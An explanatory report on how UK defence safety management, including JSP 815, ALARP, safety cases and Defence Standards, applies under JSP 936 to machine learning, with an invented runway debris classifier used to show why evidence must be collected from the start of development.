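# Evidence-based safety management in defence applied to machine learning

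## How UK defence manages safety, and how machine learning works

Evidence-based safety management requires whoever runs an activity to show, from records and observations, that the controls on its risks to people work. The UK Ministry of Defence manages safety this way across its aircraft, ships, vehicles, ranges and offices. Under Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, it now applies the same approach to machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence in which software gets its behaviour from data. JSPs are policy documents that apply across UK defence.

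The legal basis for safety management in UK defence is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their employees, and anyone else affected by the work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". For UK defence, the employer is the Secretary of State. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026) explains that the ministry, as a Crown body, is immune from prosecution under the Act. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, instead issues a Crown Censure where it would otherwise have prosecuted. Individual officers and officials do not have this immunity.

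### Hazard, risk and ALARP

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A loose bolt on a runway is a hazard, because a jet engine can suck it in and fail. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) recommends rating risks on a five-by-five matrix. Severity runs from a single injury needing first aid to multiple deaths, and likelihood, usually per calendar year, runs from under 5% to over 75%. Each cell has a rating from very low to very high, which determines how senior a person must be to accept the risk. The matrix doesn't distinguish between likelihoods under 5%, so a 4% yearly chance of killing several people shares a cell with a one-in-a-million chance. The ministry therefore lets its organisations and regulators use other scales locally.

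The Ministry of Defence's risk assessment has five steps. The assessor identifies the hazards, works out who might be harmed and how, evaluates the risks and chooses controls, records and implements the findings, and later reviews the assessment. The ministry's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024) ranks controls from most to least effective: remove the hazard, replace it with something less dangerous, use engineering to isolate people from it, change how people work, and give them protective equipment. For example, a fastener that cannot work loose is a better control than a daily patrol to look for loose bolts.

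Risks must be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk is ALARP when the money, time and effort needed for any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. Suppose a new runway sweeper costs £120,000 and would prevent harm that economists value at £100,000. An ordinary investment test would reject it, but under ALARP the airfield should buy it, because the cost is only slightly above the benefit. If the sweeper cost £5 million, the airfield would probably not have to buy it. Element 4 does not say how many times greater than the benefit the cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate, so this requires judgement, and the person who controls the activity must show the disproportion. In practice, as the Ministry of Defence advises in JSP 376, that person starts with recognised good practice for similar equipment and uses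 cost-benefit analysis only where the answer is unclear.

A risk can be ALARP and still be high, so there is a second test, tolerability, which is whether the remaining risk is worth taking for the benefit it brings. The Ministry of Defence divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. Only exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat or saving a life, can justify a risk in the unacceptable region. The boundaries depend on circumstances, so a risk that is intolerable in peacetime may be tolerable in war.

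The ministry's texts do not fully separate the two tests, ALARP and tolerability. Element 4 treats a risk as tolerable "under most circumstances" once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, which is also the ALARP test. It also explains "tolerated" as "accepted", while the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), which bears the same date, warns that tolerable does not mean acceptable. JSP 376 distinguishes the tests more clearly by explaining that a risk may be ALARP because no practicable measure is left, yet intolerable because wider society would not put up with it.

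Anyone who cannot reduce a risk until it is ALARP and tolerable must pass it up the chain of command. They must also do so if they are unsure whether the existing controls are adequate, even if nothing has gone wrong. For systems too complex or novel for a single risk assessment, the ministry also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

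### The safety management system

An organisation with several hundred thousand people cannot rely on individual conscientiousness to manage safety. A safety management system (SMS) is the set of practices, processes, documents and information systems an organisation uses to direct and control safety. UK defence has one overarching SMS, which the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System (SMS)* (version 1.3, September 2026) sets out.

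UK defence manages safety through a four-stage cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act. Managers plan their controls, put them in place, check whether they work, and act on what they find, then repeat the cycle. An airfield might plan two runway inspections a day, carry them out, count the debris that inspectors missed but pilots reported, and add a third inspection at dusk.

JSP 815 sets the outcomes that safety management must achieve and leaves the means open, an approach the ministry calls goal-based. For example, it does not specify how many inspections an airfield must hold. The ministry also devolves accountability to its Defence Areas. Since the reorganisation known as Defence Reform, there have been four: the Department of State, the Armed Forces, the National Armaments Director Group (which buys equipment) and the Defence Nuclear Enterprise. Each must write safety management arrangements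 that suit its own work and show that they comply with JSP 815. For particular high-risk activities, the ministry can also appoint duty holders, named people who are personally accountable for risks to life.

The content of the system comes in 12 Elements:

1. Leadership, governance and culture
2. Organisation and dependencies
3. Legislation, policy, regulations and guidance
4. Risk assessments and safety cases
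5. Supervision, contracting and control activities
6. Personnel competence, resources and training
7. Equipment design, manufacture and maintenance
8. Infrastructure design, build and maintenance
9. Performance, management information and reporting
10. Accident and incident management and emergency response
11. Communications and stakeholder engagement
12. Assurance

The Elements contain 72 Expectations, each describing something a Defence Area should have in place. Each Expectation has Performance Statements, which describe what the arrangement looks like at four levels of assurance: unsatisfactory, limited, moderate and substantial. For example, Expectation 4.7 covers safety cases. An Area is unsatisfactory if there is little or no evidence that it identifies where it needs safety cases. It is limited if it writes some, but inconsistently and with significant gaps in evidence or scope.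 It is moderate if it has structured arguments with minor weaknesses and updates them periodically. It is substantial if it identifies every system that needs a safety case, demonstrates robustly that the risks are ALARP and tolerable, and keeps the case current throughout the system's life. The levels are cumulative, so an Area must meet the requirements for moderate before it can reach substantial.

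Assessors largely grade evidence. For a substantial rating, an Area needs "robust evidence" that its controls are embedded, help to manage its key risks and operate as intended. A control that works well but produces no evidence would score badly. JSP 815 uses "should" for its general instruction to take an evidence-based approach, which in the ministry's convention marks good practice, while "must" marks a compulsory requirement. However, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 12* (2026) requires Defence Areas to provide evidence that they comply with law, policy and regulation, although they may choose their own audit methods.

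The Ministry of Defence aligned JSP 815 with ISO 45001, the international standard for occupational health and safety management, and added requirements of its own. The ministry's *JSP 815 Annex F* (2026) compares the two. Under JSP 815, Areas should assess the safety risks of equipment over its entire life, from concept to disposal, whereas ISO 45001 covers the life cycle only in its guidance annex. JSP 815 also includes major software changes among the equipment changes that Areas must evaluate and approve. Leaders should base decisions about cost, schedule and military performance on data, including the likely effect on safety. Annex F lists no counterpart in ISO 45001 for that Expectation.

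### Policies, regulators and lines of defence

JSP 815 is the top of a stack of documents. The table shows the ones that matter most for equipment.

| Document | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 815 | The safety management system as a whole | All Defence Areas |
| JSP 375 | Arrangements for complying with health and safety law, with a chapter for each hazard or work environment | All Defence Areas, as a minimum standard |
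| JSP 376 | Safety in acquiring, operating and disposing of military capabilities | Programme owners and users |
| DSA 02 series | Defence safety regulations for particular domains | Everyone in the regulated activity, unless the regulator grants a waiver or exemption |
| DSA 03 series | Codes of practice, including acceptable means of complying with the regulations | Guidance for regulated organisations |
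| Defence Standard 00-056 | Requirements and guidance for achieving and managing safety | Suppliers, through their contracts |

The Directorate of Defence Safety and Support owns the three JSPs. The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) owns the DSA series. It is a separate body that regulates safety, investigates accidents and checks whether the rest of defence complies. Its regulations exist mainly because some civilian law does not apply to the armed forces. Where Parliament or ministers have exempted defence from a statute, the Secretary of State's policy is to achieve results at least as good, so far as is reasonably practicable, and the DSA writes and enforces rules to achieve this. The DSA also regulates where there is a gap in the law, or where the ministry's senior safety committee judges the law inadequate for a high-risk military activity.

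Defence Reform has kept the Defence Safety Authority (DSA) in its role. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023), a three-star military officer leads it, with operational independence from financial and political pressure. The September 2026 operating model keeps it as the independent regulator, assurer and investigator, outside the "Safety Function" that writes policy. The DSA is separate from the people who run military activities, but it is still part of the ministry and answers to the same Secretary of State. If the safety directorate or a Defence Area rejects a regulation that the DSA intends to make, the dispute goes to the ministry's Permanent Secretary and may then go to ministers.

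The DSA's eight regulators cover aviation, maritime activity, land systems, nuclear activities, explosives, medical services, fire and environmental protection. None has artificial intelligence as its domain.

The Ministry of Defence organises its safety checks into three lines of defence, a term from financial audit, not warfare. In the first line, the people who run an activity check their own work. In Element 12, the ministry acknowledges that they may lack independence but values their knowledge of the job. The second line consists of safety specialists from the same Defence Area, who are separate from the unit but share its management chain. The DSA is the third line. A parallel set of lines covers the management arrangements themselves: the Areas check their own arrangements, the safety directorate checks the Areas, and the Government Internal Audit Agency audits the directorate's work.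 Together, these checks provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that an organisation or system meets its requirements.

The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, gave five of the eight organisations in its summary table limited assurance for safety. The Royal Air Force's Air Command, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the UK Hydrographic Office had moderate assurance, and none had substantial assurance. The Authority found that failures came mostly from poor implementation of existing policy, and seldom from gaps in the policy. It also found that organisations tend to treat governance meetings, internal assurance products and expressions of confidence as if they amounted to control of risk, although such indicators "do not reliably predict safe outcomes". These findings deserve weight because the Authority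 has access to accident investigations as well as self-assessments. However, they describe the year before the new operating model took effect on 1 April 2026, so they do not show how well the revised arrangements work.

### How machine learning works

Most machine learning used to recognise things in images is supervised learning, in which a computer adjusts a formula until its outputs match the correct answers people have supplied for a large set of examples. In an invented example, a vehicle with a camera drives along the runway, and a program called an image classifier sorts each photograph into one of two classes, "debris" or "clear".

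A team first gathers data, say 10,000 photographs of runways, and people label each one by hand. A computer represents a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel.

The model is a formula that turns such a list into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the estimated probability that the photograph shows debris. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The weights are random at the start, so the outputs are useless.

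Training is the adjustment of the weights. For each photograph the training program computes a penalty, or loss, that grows as *p* departs from the label. A common choice is −ln *p* when the label is "debris" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "clear". If a photograph does show a bolt, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average loss over the examples, *L*, depends on the weights, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight *w* would lower it. The program then takes a small step in that direction:

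*w* ← *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, until further steps bring little improvement.

Using the finished model on new photographs is called inference. The weights stay fixed during this stage. For each photograph, the model outputs a number, such as 0.83, and ordinary code raises an alert if that number is above a threshold. People set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bolts but also stops more flights because of false alarms, such as those caused by patches of wet tar.

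A model with millions of weights can come close to memorising its examples, so its score on the photographs that shaped it says little about its score on others. Teams therefore divide their data into three sets. Training data produce the model. Test data are photographs that the developers hold back from training and use to check progress and compare versions. Verification data belong to a separate team, which uses them to judge the result and keeps them from the developers. (Many machine learning textbooks call the second set "validation data" and the third "test data", a standing source of confusion.)

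The third set is needed because a version chosen for its high score on one set of photographs tends to be less accurate than that score. Suppose developers build 50 versions of the classifier, each of which is right 95% of the time, and test them all on the same 1,000 photographs. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best of the 50 will score around 96.5%. The developers will choose that version, and its score will overstate its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Real versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Testing the chosen version on photographs that played no part in the choice avoids the bias.

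These scores hold only for photographs taken under certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and has been shown to perform acceptably. For the runway classifier, these might be daylight, dry asphalt, one model of camera two metres above the ground, and a vehicle speed below 30 kilometres an hour. If the airfield wants to use the classifier on wet concrete, that condition becomes part of the ODD only once somebody has shown that the classifier performs acceptably there. The ODD is a written description that the basic model does not enforce, so the model still outputs a number between 0 and 1 for a photograph of a snow-covered runway.

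A programmer writing the same classifier by hand would have to state rules, such as that a dark patch of a certain size with a sharp edge and a shadow counts as debris. Another engineer could read those rules, trace each one to a requirement, and edit any that were wrong. In a learned system, programmers still write the formula, the training procedure and the code that handles the camera and the alert, but nobody writes the rules for telling a bolt from a tar stain. That distinction depends on the weights, and usually no single weight represents "bolt" or "shadow". To change it, engineers typically change the examples or the training procedure and train the model again, which can also alter its output on photographs unrelated to the original fault.

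## Why JSP 936 asks for evidence from the start of development

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the UK Ministry of Defence's rules for AI. Its "Safety" section has only five paragraphs (190 to 194), and the first contains the request for early evidence.

### What the safety paragraphs require

Under paragraph 190, "there must be sufficient evidence to support a meaningful SMS" for AI systems that affect safety. The paragraph does not make early collection compulsory, but this evidence "may need to be collected and managed from the earliest stages of development" because many AI applications and their data sets are large and complex. "Must" and "should" have the same meanings as in JSP 815, but the preface does not define "may need to". The table sorts all five paragraphs by the strength of their wording.

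| Paragraph | Must | Should | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | Have sufficient evidence to support a meaningful SMS | | Collect and manage it from the earliest stages ("may need to") |
| 191 | Analyse any safety risks unique to AI and include them in the wider safety cases and risk assessments | | |
| 192 | Assess safety risks early in the AI lifecycle, and manage those identified coherently and proportionately throughout it | | Show compliance with Defence Standards 00-056 (system safety) and 00-055 (software safety) "where appropriate" |
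| 193 | | Analyse the reasonably predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with, in benign and hostile settings, and operation outside the ODD | |
| 194 | Apply JSP 892, the ministry's risk management policy, and manage risk fast enough to keep pace with AI development | Count wider societal concerns, as well as direct harm, among the consequences of failure | |

On its own, paragraph 190 requires a team to have enough evidence but does not specify when to gather it. A team could comply by gathering all of it in the last month of a project. Other paragraphs require work that cannot be left that late. Paragraph 13 requires teams to apply the JSP from the outset, which a footnote defines as the earliest point at which anyone identifies that AI might be used. Paragraph 161 requires teams to record where their data came from, starting at the point of collection.

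The ministry relaxes all these requirements in the cover note, which describes the JSP as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply. The main text has a similar procedure called tailoring, under which a team that cannot comply with a "must" has to assess and manage the added risk.

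The November 2024 text, version 1.1, still appears to be the current public version. In April 2026, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, listed it as the enacted version. The ministry had promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

The ministry planned to develop Part 2, the guidance, during 2024. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that Part 2 exists but is not public. Another page of the tool, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes some of the guidance. Teams begin with five questions: what they want to achieve, why they are using AI, whom it might affect, where they will use it, and how it might fail. They record the answers in an evidence log, which they add to as data come in, and they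 can leave some questions open at first. This guidance concerns ethical risk, but the answer to the last question would also start a hazard analysis.

### The argument behind paragraph 190

Paragraph 190 compresses an argument into a few lines. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. UK defence manages safety on the basis of evidence.
2. A safety-related AI system therefore needs enough evidence for people to manage its safety.
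3. AI systems and their data sets are so large and complex that some of this evidence is impossible, or too expensive, to recover later.
4. So teams should collect that evidence while they develop the system.

The ministry states the first two steps explicitly. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the ministry only hints at by mentioning size and complexity. Size alone does not cause evidence to be lost, since a team can store a very large data set.

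Engineers traditionally check software by tracing each system requirement down to high-level software requirements (what the software should do), then to low-level requirements (how it will do it), and finally to the code. If the records are lost, a patient engineer can reconstruct much of this trail by reading the code. In paragraph 139, the ministry acknowledges that with machine learning the trail often breaks at the low-level requirements. The runway classifier, for example, has no low-level requirements for telling bolts from tar stains.

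In paragraph 144, the ministry substitutes a demonstration that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Much of the proof then has to come from the development process rather than the finished product. People can observe that process only while it is happening, or afterwards through whatever records were kept.

### What a team can and cannot recover

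A team that starts collecting evidence late loses more of some kinds of record than others. For example, the team behind the runway classifier might have kept only the finished model and its 10,000 labelled photographs.

The team could recover some of the photographs' origins from the dates and camera details stored in the files, but it could not recover photographs that somebody threw away before labelling. If an engineer had deleted 2,000 blurred ones, nobody could tell from the remaining set that the classifier had never been trained on blurred images. People might also not remember whether the labellers counted loose fragments of tar as debris. The team could settle that by labelling everything again. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 photographs would take about 56 hours, while ten million would take about 55,600 hours, which is more than 30 years of work for one person. The ministry's point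 about size does hold here, because relabelling becomes impractical as the data set grows.

Teams also discard training runs. The winning version's score is biased upwards, as in the earlier example of 50 classifiers, and the size of the bias depends on how many versions the developers tried. Suppose the chosen classifier scored 96.5% on 1,000 test photographs, and that all the versions were equally good and made independent errors. The score then overstates the true accuracy by roughly

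σ × *m*(*n*)

where σ is the chance variation in a single score, about 0.69 percentage points here, and *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 5 versions *m* is about 1.16, so the overstatement is 0.8 points. For 500 versions *m* is about 3.04, and the overstatement is 2.1 points. Without a record of *n*, an assessor cannot tell whether to expect an accuracy near 95.7% or near 94.4%.

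The discarded runs might also have contained evidence against the safety claim. Perhaps a third of them missed bolts in low sun, which would suggest that the chosen version did well there by luck. The team could repeat the runs to see how much the results vary, which might take only a few days of computing for a small classifier. Repeating the runs would not show how many versions the developers originally compared, but that number matters much less if a separate team can measure the chosen version on fresh verification data.

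Design choices are different because their effects remain visible after the reasons for them are lost. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide might show four metres of runway, so that each pixel covers one millimetre. If an engineer shrinks it to 224 pixels to speed up training, each pixel covers about 18 millimetres, and a 10-millimetre nut is smaller than a pixel. The ministry recommends that teams justify and document such choices and trace them to requirements. If the engineer left without doing so, the team could still discover the problem by testing the classifier on small nuts. It could also write a justification two years later, but this would be less believable than a note made at the time, because its author would already know how the system performed.

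Teams decide whether to use AI before any model exists. If an AI component carries a risk rated major or above, the ministry recommends that teams record why they chose AI over existing technology and get that reasoning agreed at the appropriate level.

Verification data are the clearest example of evidence that can be permanently lost. Once developers have studied the photographs reserved for the final check, or tuned the model to them, no documentation can make the check independent again, and the team has to collect new photographs. That might take a week of driving for dry asphalt in daylight, but photographs of ice might have to wait until next winter, and photographs of an adversary's equipment might be impossible to get.

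This problem is worse for models trained on huge public collections of text and images, because the buyer may not know what those collections contained. A practitioner in enterprise software, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), said that evaluation is essential but is undermined by how hard it is to build benchmarks the model has not already seen. This single civilian account illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

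The ministry's "may need to" therefore seems about right. A team with a small model and a short list of conditions can rebuild much of what it failed to record, but this is often impossible with a large model. No team can make a test unseen again once its developers have seen it.

### Evidence about organisations and evidence about products

In safety management, "evidence" can mean evidence that an organisation manages safety, such as training records, signed risk assessments and minutes showing that someone acted on an incident report. It can also mean evidence that a product is safe, such as a finding that a classifier missed 12 of 1,000 pieces of debris in daylight on dry asphalt.

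An airfield with excellent records could be running a classifier that misses one bolt in ten, and a badly run airfield could have bought a good one. Still, evidence about the organisation and evidence about the classifier support each other. An assessor who reads that the classifier missed only 12 pieces of debris also needs organisational evidence that the people who counted were separate from the developers.

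JSP 815 mostly asks for evidence about the organisation. Like ISO 45001, it is mainly about protecting people at work. The UK Ministry of Defence says the document's purpose is to give direction on meeting the duty of care to personnel. It covers product safety mainly in Expectation 4.7, on safety cases, and Element 7, on equipment, which also covers the risks of integrating systems. Even there, the assessor grades the Defence Area, although the top grade for safety cases depends partly on the risks of the Area's systems.

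This makes the wording of paragraph 190 awkward. Taken literally, it requires enough evidence to support a management system, which a Defence Area might supply without counting what the classifier misses. It is more sensible to read it as requiring evidence of how the product behaves, because managers need to know this before they can decide to accept a risk, restrict a system or withdraw it. Paragraphs 191 and 192 support this reading because they direct AI risks into safety cases and, where appropriate, to the Defence Standards for system and software safety.

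In paragraph 190, the ministry also calls evidence-based safety management "a fundamental principle" of JSP 815. The current text of JSP 815 only partly supports this. The ministry describes the system's purpose and approach in terms of goals, devolved accountability and continual improvement. It requires Defence Areas to "demonstrate" compliance, but does not list evidence as a principle. The demand for evidence is much clearer in the grading statements and in Element 12, on assurance, so "a fundamental principle" fits how assessors apply JSP 815 better than how the ministry introduces it. The comparison is slightly unfair because the ministry wrote JSP 936 when version 1.2 of JSP 815 was in force, and the current version, 1.3, dates from September 2026.

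The ministry has applied the same division to its governance of AI. Each of its component organisations nominates a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits a yearly statement on how the organisation governs AI, backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first statements, says that these officers do not test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. A complete set of statements could therefore show that the organisations have the right committees and escalation routes without showing whether any particular model is safe.

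### Research, prototypes and models bought ready-made

The obvious complaint about early evidence is its cost to research. The ministry applies JSP 936 to research at all Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that runs from basic principles to systems proven in service, and much of that research will never become equipment. Let *c* be the cost of keeping records on one project, *R* the cost of rebuilding them later, and *p* the fraction of projects that reach service. Keeping records from the start saves money on average when

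*c* < *p* × *R*

If one project in 20 reaches service and rebuilding the records would cost £300,000, it is worth spending up to £15,000 per project on keeping records. For evidence that nobody can rebuild, *R* is the cost of doing without it, which may mean collecting a new data set or abandoning the system. It is therefore worth recording facts that are cheap to record and easily lost on every project, such as where the photographs came from and who has seen the reserved ones. Large test campaigns are expensive and repeatable, so they can wait until somebody wants to use the system.

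The ministry's answer is to apply the JSP proportionately. Paragraph 16 recommends matching its application to the maturity and nature of the AI, and the cover note warns against inadvertently handicapping research. But paragraph 16 does not specify what a research team should keep at each level of maturity. Researchers must therefore guess which records a future safety case will need before anyone has written its claims, and they might save far too much out of caution or almost nothing because they are in a hurry.

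The complaint is stronger when a military need is urgent. *The UK's AI Principles* acknowledges that urgent needs may call for a different approach to handling and owning risk, but warns that adding ethical considerations late in a project will inevitably cause delay and cost. It gives no figures for this. The warning is plausible for evidence that a team would have to recreate, but less so for a form that someone could fill in at any time.

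Missing records are a harder problem when a prototype becomes a product, because the people who need them are often not those who skipped them. In *Laying the Groundwork*, the UK Ministry of Defence expects more AI systems to pass from research and acquisition teams to operational organisations, and reports that some organisations are formalising coordination groups to keep oversight continuous. JSP 936 also requires a check before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model. The risk owner (the person who must understand a risk and decide whether to accept it) must be satisfied that there is appropriate access to information about the model's assumptions, known errors and ODD.

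A prototype without records could fail that check even if it works well. The new owner could then retrain it on properly recorded data, gather new verification data, or limit its use to conditions the team can still test. For AI already in service, the ministry asks only that it align with JSP 936 as far as possible, with the remaining requirements tailored to it.

A buyer of an already trained model was not involved when development started. The developer chose the data, discarded the failed runs and may treat the details as a trade secret. If step 3 of the argument is true, the buyer can no longer obtain some of the evidence at any reasonable price.

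The usual ways of buying equipment do not help much. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the UK has no separate route for acquiring software or AI, so it buys AI under assumptions designed for hardware. A buyer cannot inspect a model's training history on delivery the way they can measure a fastener.

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the same level of confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself, and accepts that its teams may need extra assurance capabilities to make up for missing evidence. Teams using a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test it in military conditions.

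Such tests can show how a bought model behaves in the conditions tested, but they are a poorer guide to conditions nobody thought to test, where knowledge of the training data would help most. The argument for starting early still holds despite this objection, but for a bought model, the buyer's work starts when a team first considers it. At that point the team can still write down why it chose the model, ask the seller for records while it has bargaining power, and keep its own verification data away from the seller.

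### Putting the requirement into practice

By October 2025 the ministry judged its implementation of responsible AI to be "at a formative stage". In *Laying the Groundwork* it reported that work to turn high-level policy into usable guidance for specific applications was still under way. The most significant challenge across all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. These are the organisations' own accounts, so their admissions of difficulty are more persuasive than their reports of progress.

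Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow came to a similar view in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), a review of JSP 936 Part 1 that identifies eight areas of difficulty. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary, the paper concludes that the JSP is a foundation for governance that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. Cockburn and Farrow interpreted the directive's requirements in a structured way, so their eight areas show where the text is likely to be hard to apply, not how often projects have failed to apply it.

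The difficulty over adequacy comes from the word "sufficient" in paragraph 190. The ministry declines to provide a scale of dependability. It requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, and leaves risk owners to judge, throughout the AI's life, whether the evidence is adequate. Two risk owners could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results for the runway classifier without either breaking the rule.

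The Defence AI Centre, one of the two bodies that manage JSP 936 for the ministry, has since begun to add detail to the policy with its AI Practitioner's Handbook (2026). Tom Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook as organised around the AI lifecycle, with a process map of recommended activities, evidence requirements and routes for escalation. The handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle of review.

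The handbook's most practical contribution to early evidence is a set of templates. A model card is a short document that covers the model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and is updated as the model changes. Data cards and system cards add the wider context. For the runway classifier, a model card begun in the first week could note that the team shrank its photographs to 224 pixels, and why. The cards make it easier to see what evidence a team has, but they help less in deciding whether it is enough, since a neatly completed card can describe a weak test. Whittaker reports that the handbook's content on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

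## Safety cases and the quality of evidence

Test results need an explanation of why they are good enough, and in UK defence that explanation belongs in the safety case, a structured argument. Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, requires this argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and supported by evidence. The standard defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

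### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is factual material that is relevant to the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two.

In Part 2 of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the ministry gives the example of a winch bought off the shelf. The manufacturer can list its hazards (it can trap hands), its failure modes (it can lock or stick) and its load limits. How much these matter depends on whether a ship uses the winch to take on supplies at sea or to launch a lifeboat. The lifeboat needs its own safety case, and work on that case may lead engineers to fit a guard around the winch. With some invented details, the part of the case about hands might look like this:

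| Part | Lifeboat winch |
|---|---|
| Claim | The winch will not crush a crew member's hand while this ship launches its lifeboat. |
| Argument | A hand is in danger only if it touches the drum while the drum is turning. The guard keeps hands away from the drum, and a switch cuts the motor if anyone removes the guard. |
| Evidence | An inspector measured the gaps in the guard and found none wider than 6 millimetres. Technicians removed the guard 50 times with the motor running, and the motor stopped every time. |

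All this evidence could be accurate and the claim could still be false. The weight of a hanging lifeboat can turn the drum with the motor off, so a sailor who removes the guard to free a stuck rope could still lose fingers. Another 500 tests of the switch would not reveal this, because the mistake is in the argument. The engineers would have to add a brake that holds the drum and test the brake.

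### What the two Defence Standards require

Defence Standard 00-056 covers whole systems and binds contractors. Its newest public issues, both dated 14 October 2023, are Part 1 Issue 8, which contains the requirements, and Part 2 Issue 6, which contains guidance. The standard has been goal-based since 2005. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how Issue 3 stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases.

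Under Part 1, a contractor identifies hazards from all credible causes and records them in a hazard log that it keeps up to date. It turns the hazards into safety requirements, designs the system to meet them, and gathers evidence that it has met each one. All the safety information from this work forms the "information set", from which the contractor draws the evidence for the safety case. A safety case report summarises the case at one point in time, and a command summary gives a commanding officer the limits and main risks. Only an accountable person, not the contractor, can use the safety case to declare a risk ALARP and tolerable.

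The Ministry of Defence also requires the evidence to be objective where practicable, diverse, and part of a case that is sound, comprehensive and trustworthy. Although the ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" in Issue 8, a table in Part 2 marks the clauses on objective, diverse and trustworthy evidence as "tailorable", so the ministry can agree to relax or waive them in a contract. A contractor's duty to supply evidence for each safety requirement is firmer, because that clause is "mandatory" and relaxing it requires a robust reason.

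Neither part contains a formula for how much evidence is enough. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a symposium paper about an earlier issue, calls this question one of the most subtle in constructing a safety argument and proposes a framework for answering it.

Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and programmable hardware, which the ministry calls programmable elements. A standards catalogue lists the July 2021 edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) as current. This is Issue 5, the edition that the Defence Safety Authority uses in its code for weapons and explosives, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026). The code lists six objectives from the standard, under which a supplier must:

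1. define safety requirements that manage the software's contribution to hazards
2. preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail
3. demonstrate that the software satisfies them
4. identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in how the software generates and uses data
5. match the confidence in all this work to the software's contribution to risk
6. address the safety consequences of software that adapts its behaviour

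The ministry has no development standard of its own for military software. The supplier proposes a civil standard, such as IEC 61508 for industrial control systems or DO-178C for aircraft software, and shows how the supplier will fill any gaps between that standard and 00-055. If the software cannot credibly contribute to a hazard or hinder protection against one, the supplier need take no further steps, provided the ministry agrees.

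The second objective is the hardest to meet with machine learning, because engineers often cannot trace a requirement into a model's weights. The Ministry of Defence accepts this in two notes to 00-056. The contractor must still maintain the intent of the requirement, record its approach in the safety management plan, and provide alternative arguments that the system meets the requirement. The notes do not describe what makes an alternative argument good. The standard is also meant to apply to unforeseen technologies, for which the contractor must propose a strategy and get a safety committee's agreement.

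### Behaviour, process and counter-evidence

Direct evidence concerns what a system does, and includes test results, trials and records of use in service. The ministry usually prefers tests as proof that a system meets a requirement, but accepts analysis where testing is impractical. For example, if a part fails once in ten million hours, engineers cannot wait for it to fail, so they calculate its failure rate from data about its components.

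Process evidence concerns how people made the system: who reviewed the requirements, which coding rules the programmers followed, and whether anyone checked the design against the hazard log. It matters most for software. A worn mechanical switch fails at random, but a software fault causes the same failure whenever certain conditions occur, and testers may never produce those conditions. A program with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input combinations, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second. In DCOP 109 the Ministry of Defence therefore rejects testing alone, calls a rigorous development process "the only viable method" of mitigating hazards from software faults, and requires more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

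Process evidence is indirect, which is a weakness because a careful team can still write a dangerous program, especially if it misunderstood the hazard at the start. It supports a claim about a product only if similar processes have tended to produce safe products before. Decades of experience support that assumption for conventional software, but there is much less experience with learned models.

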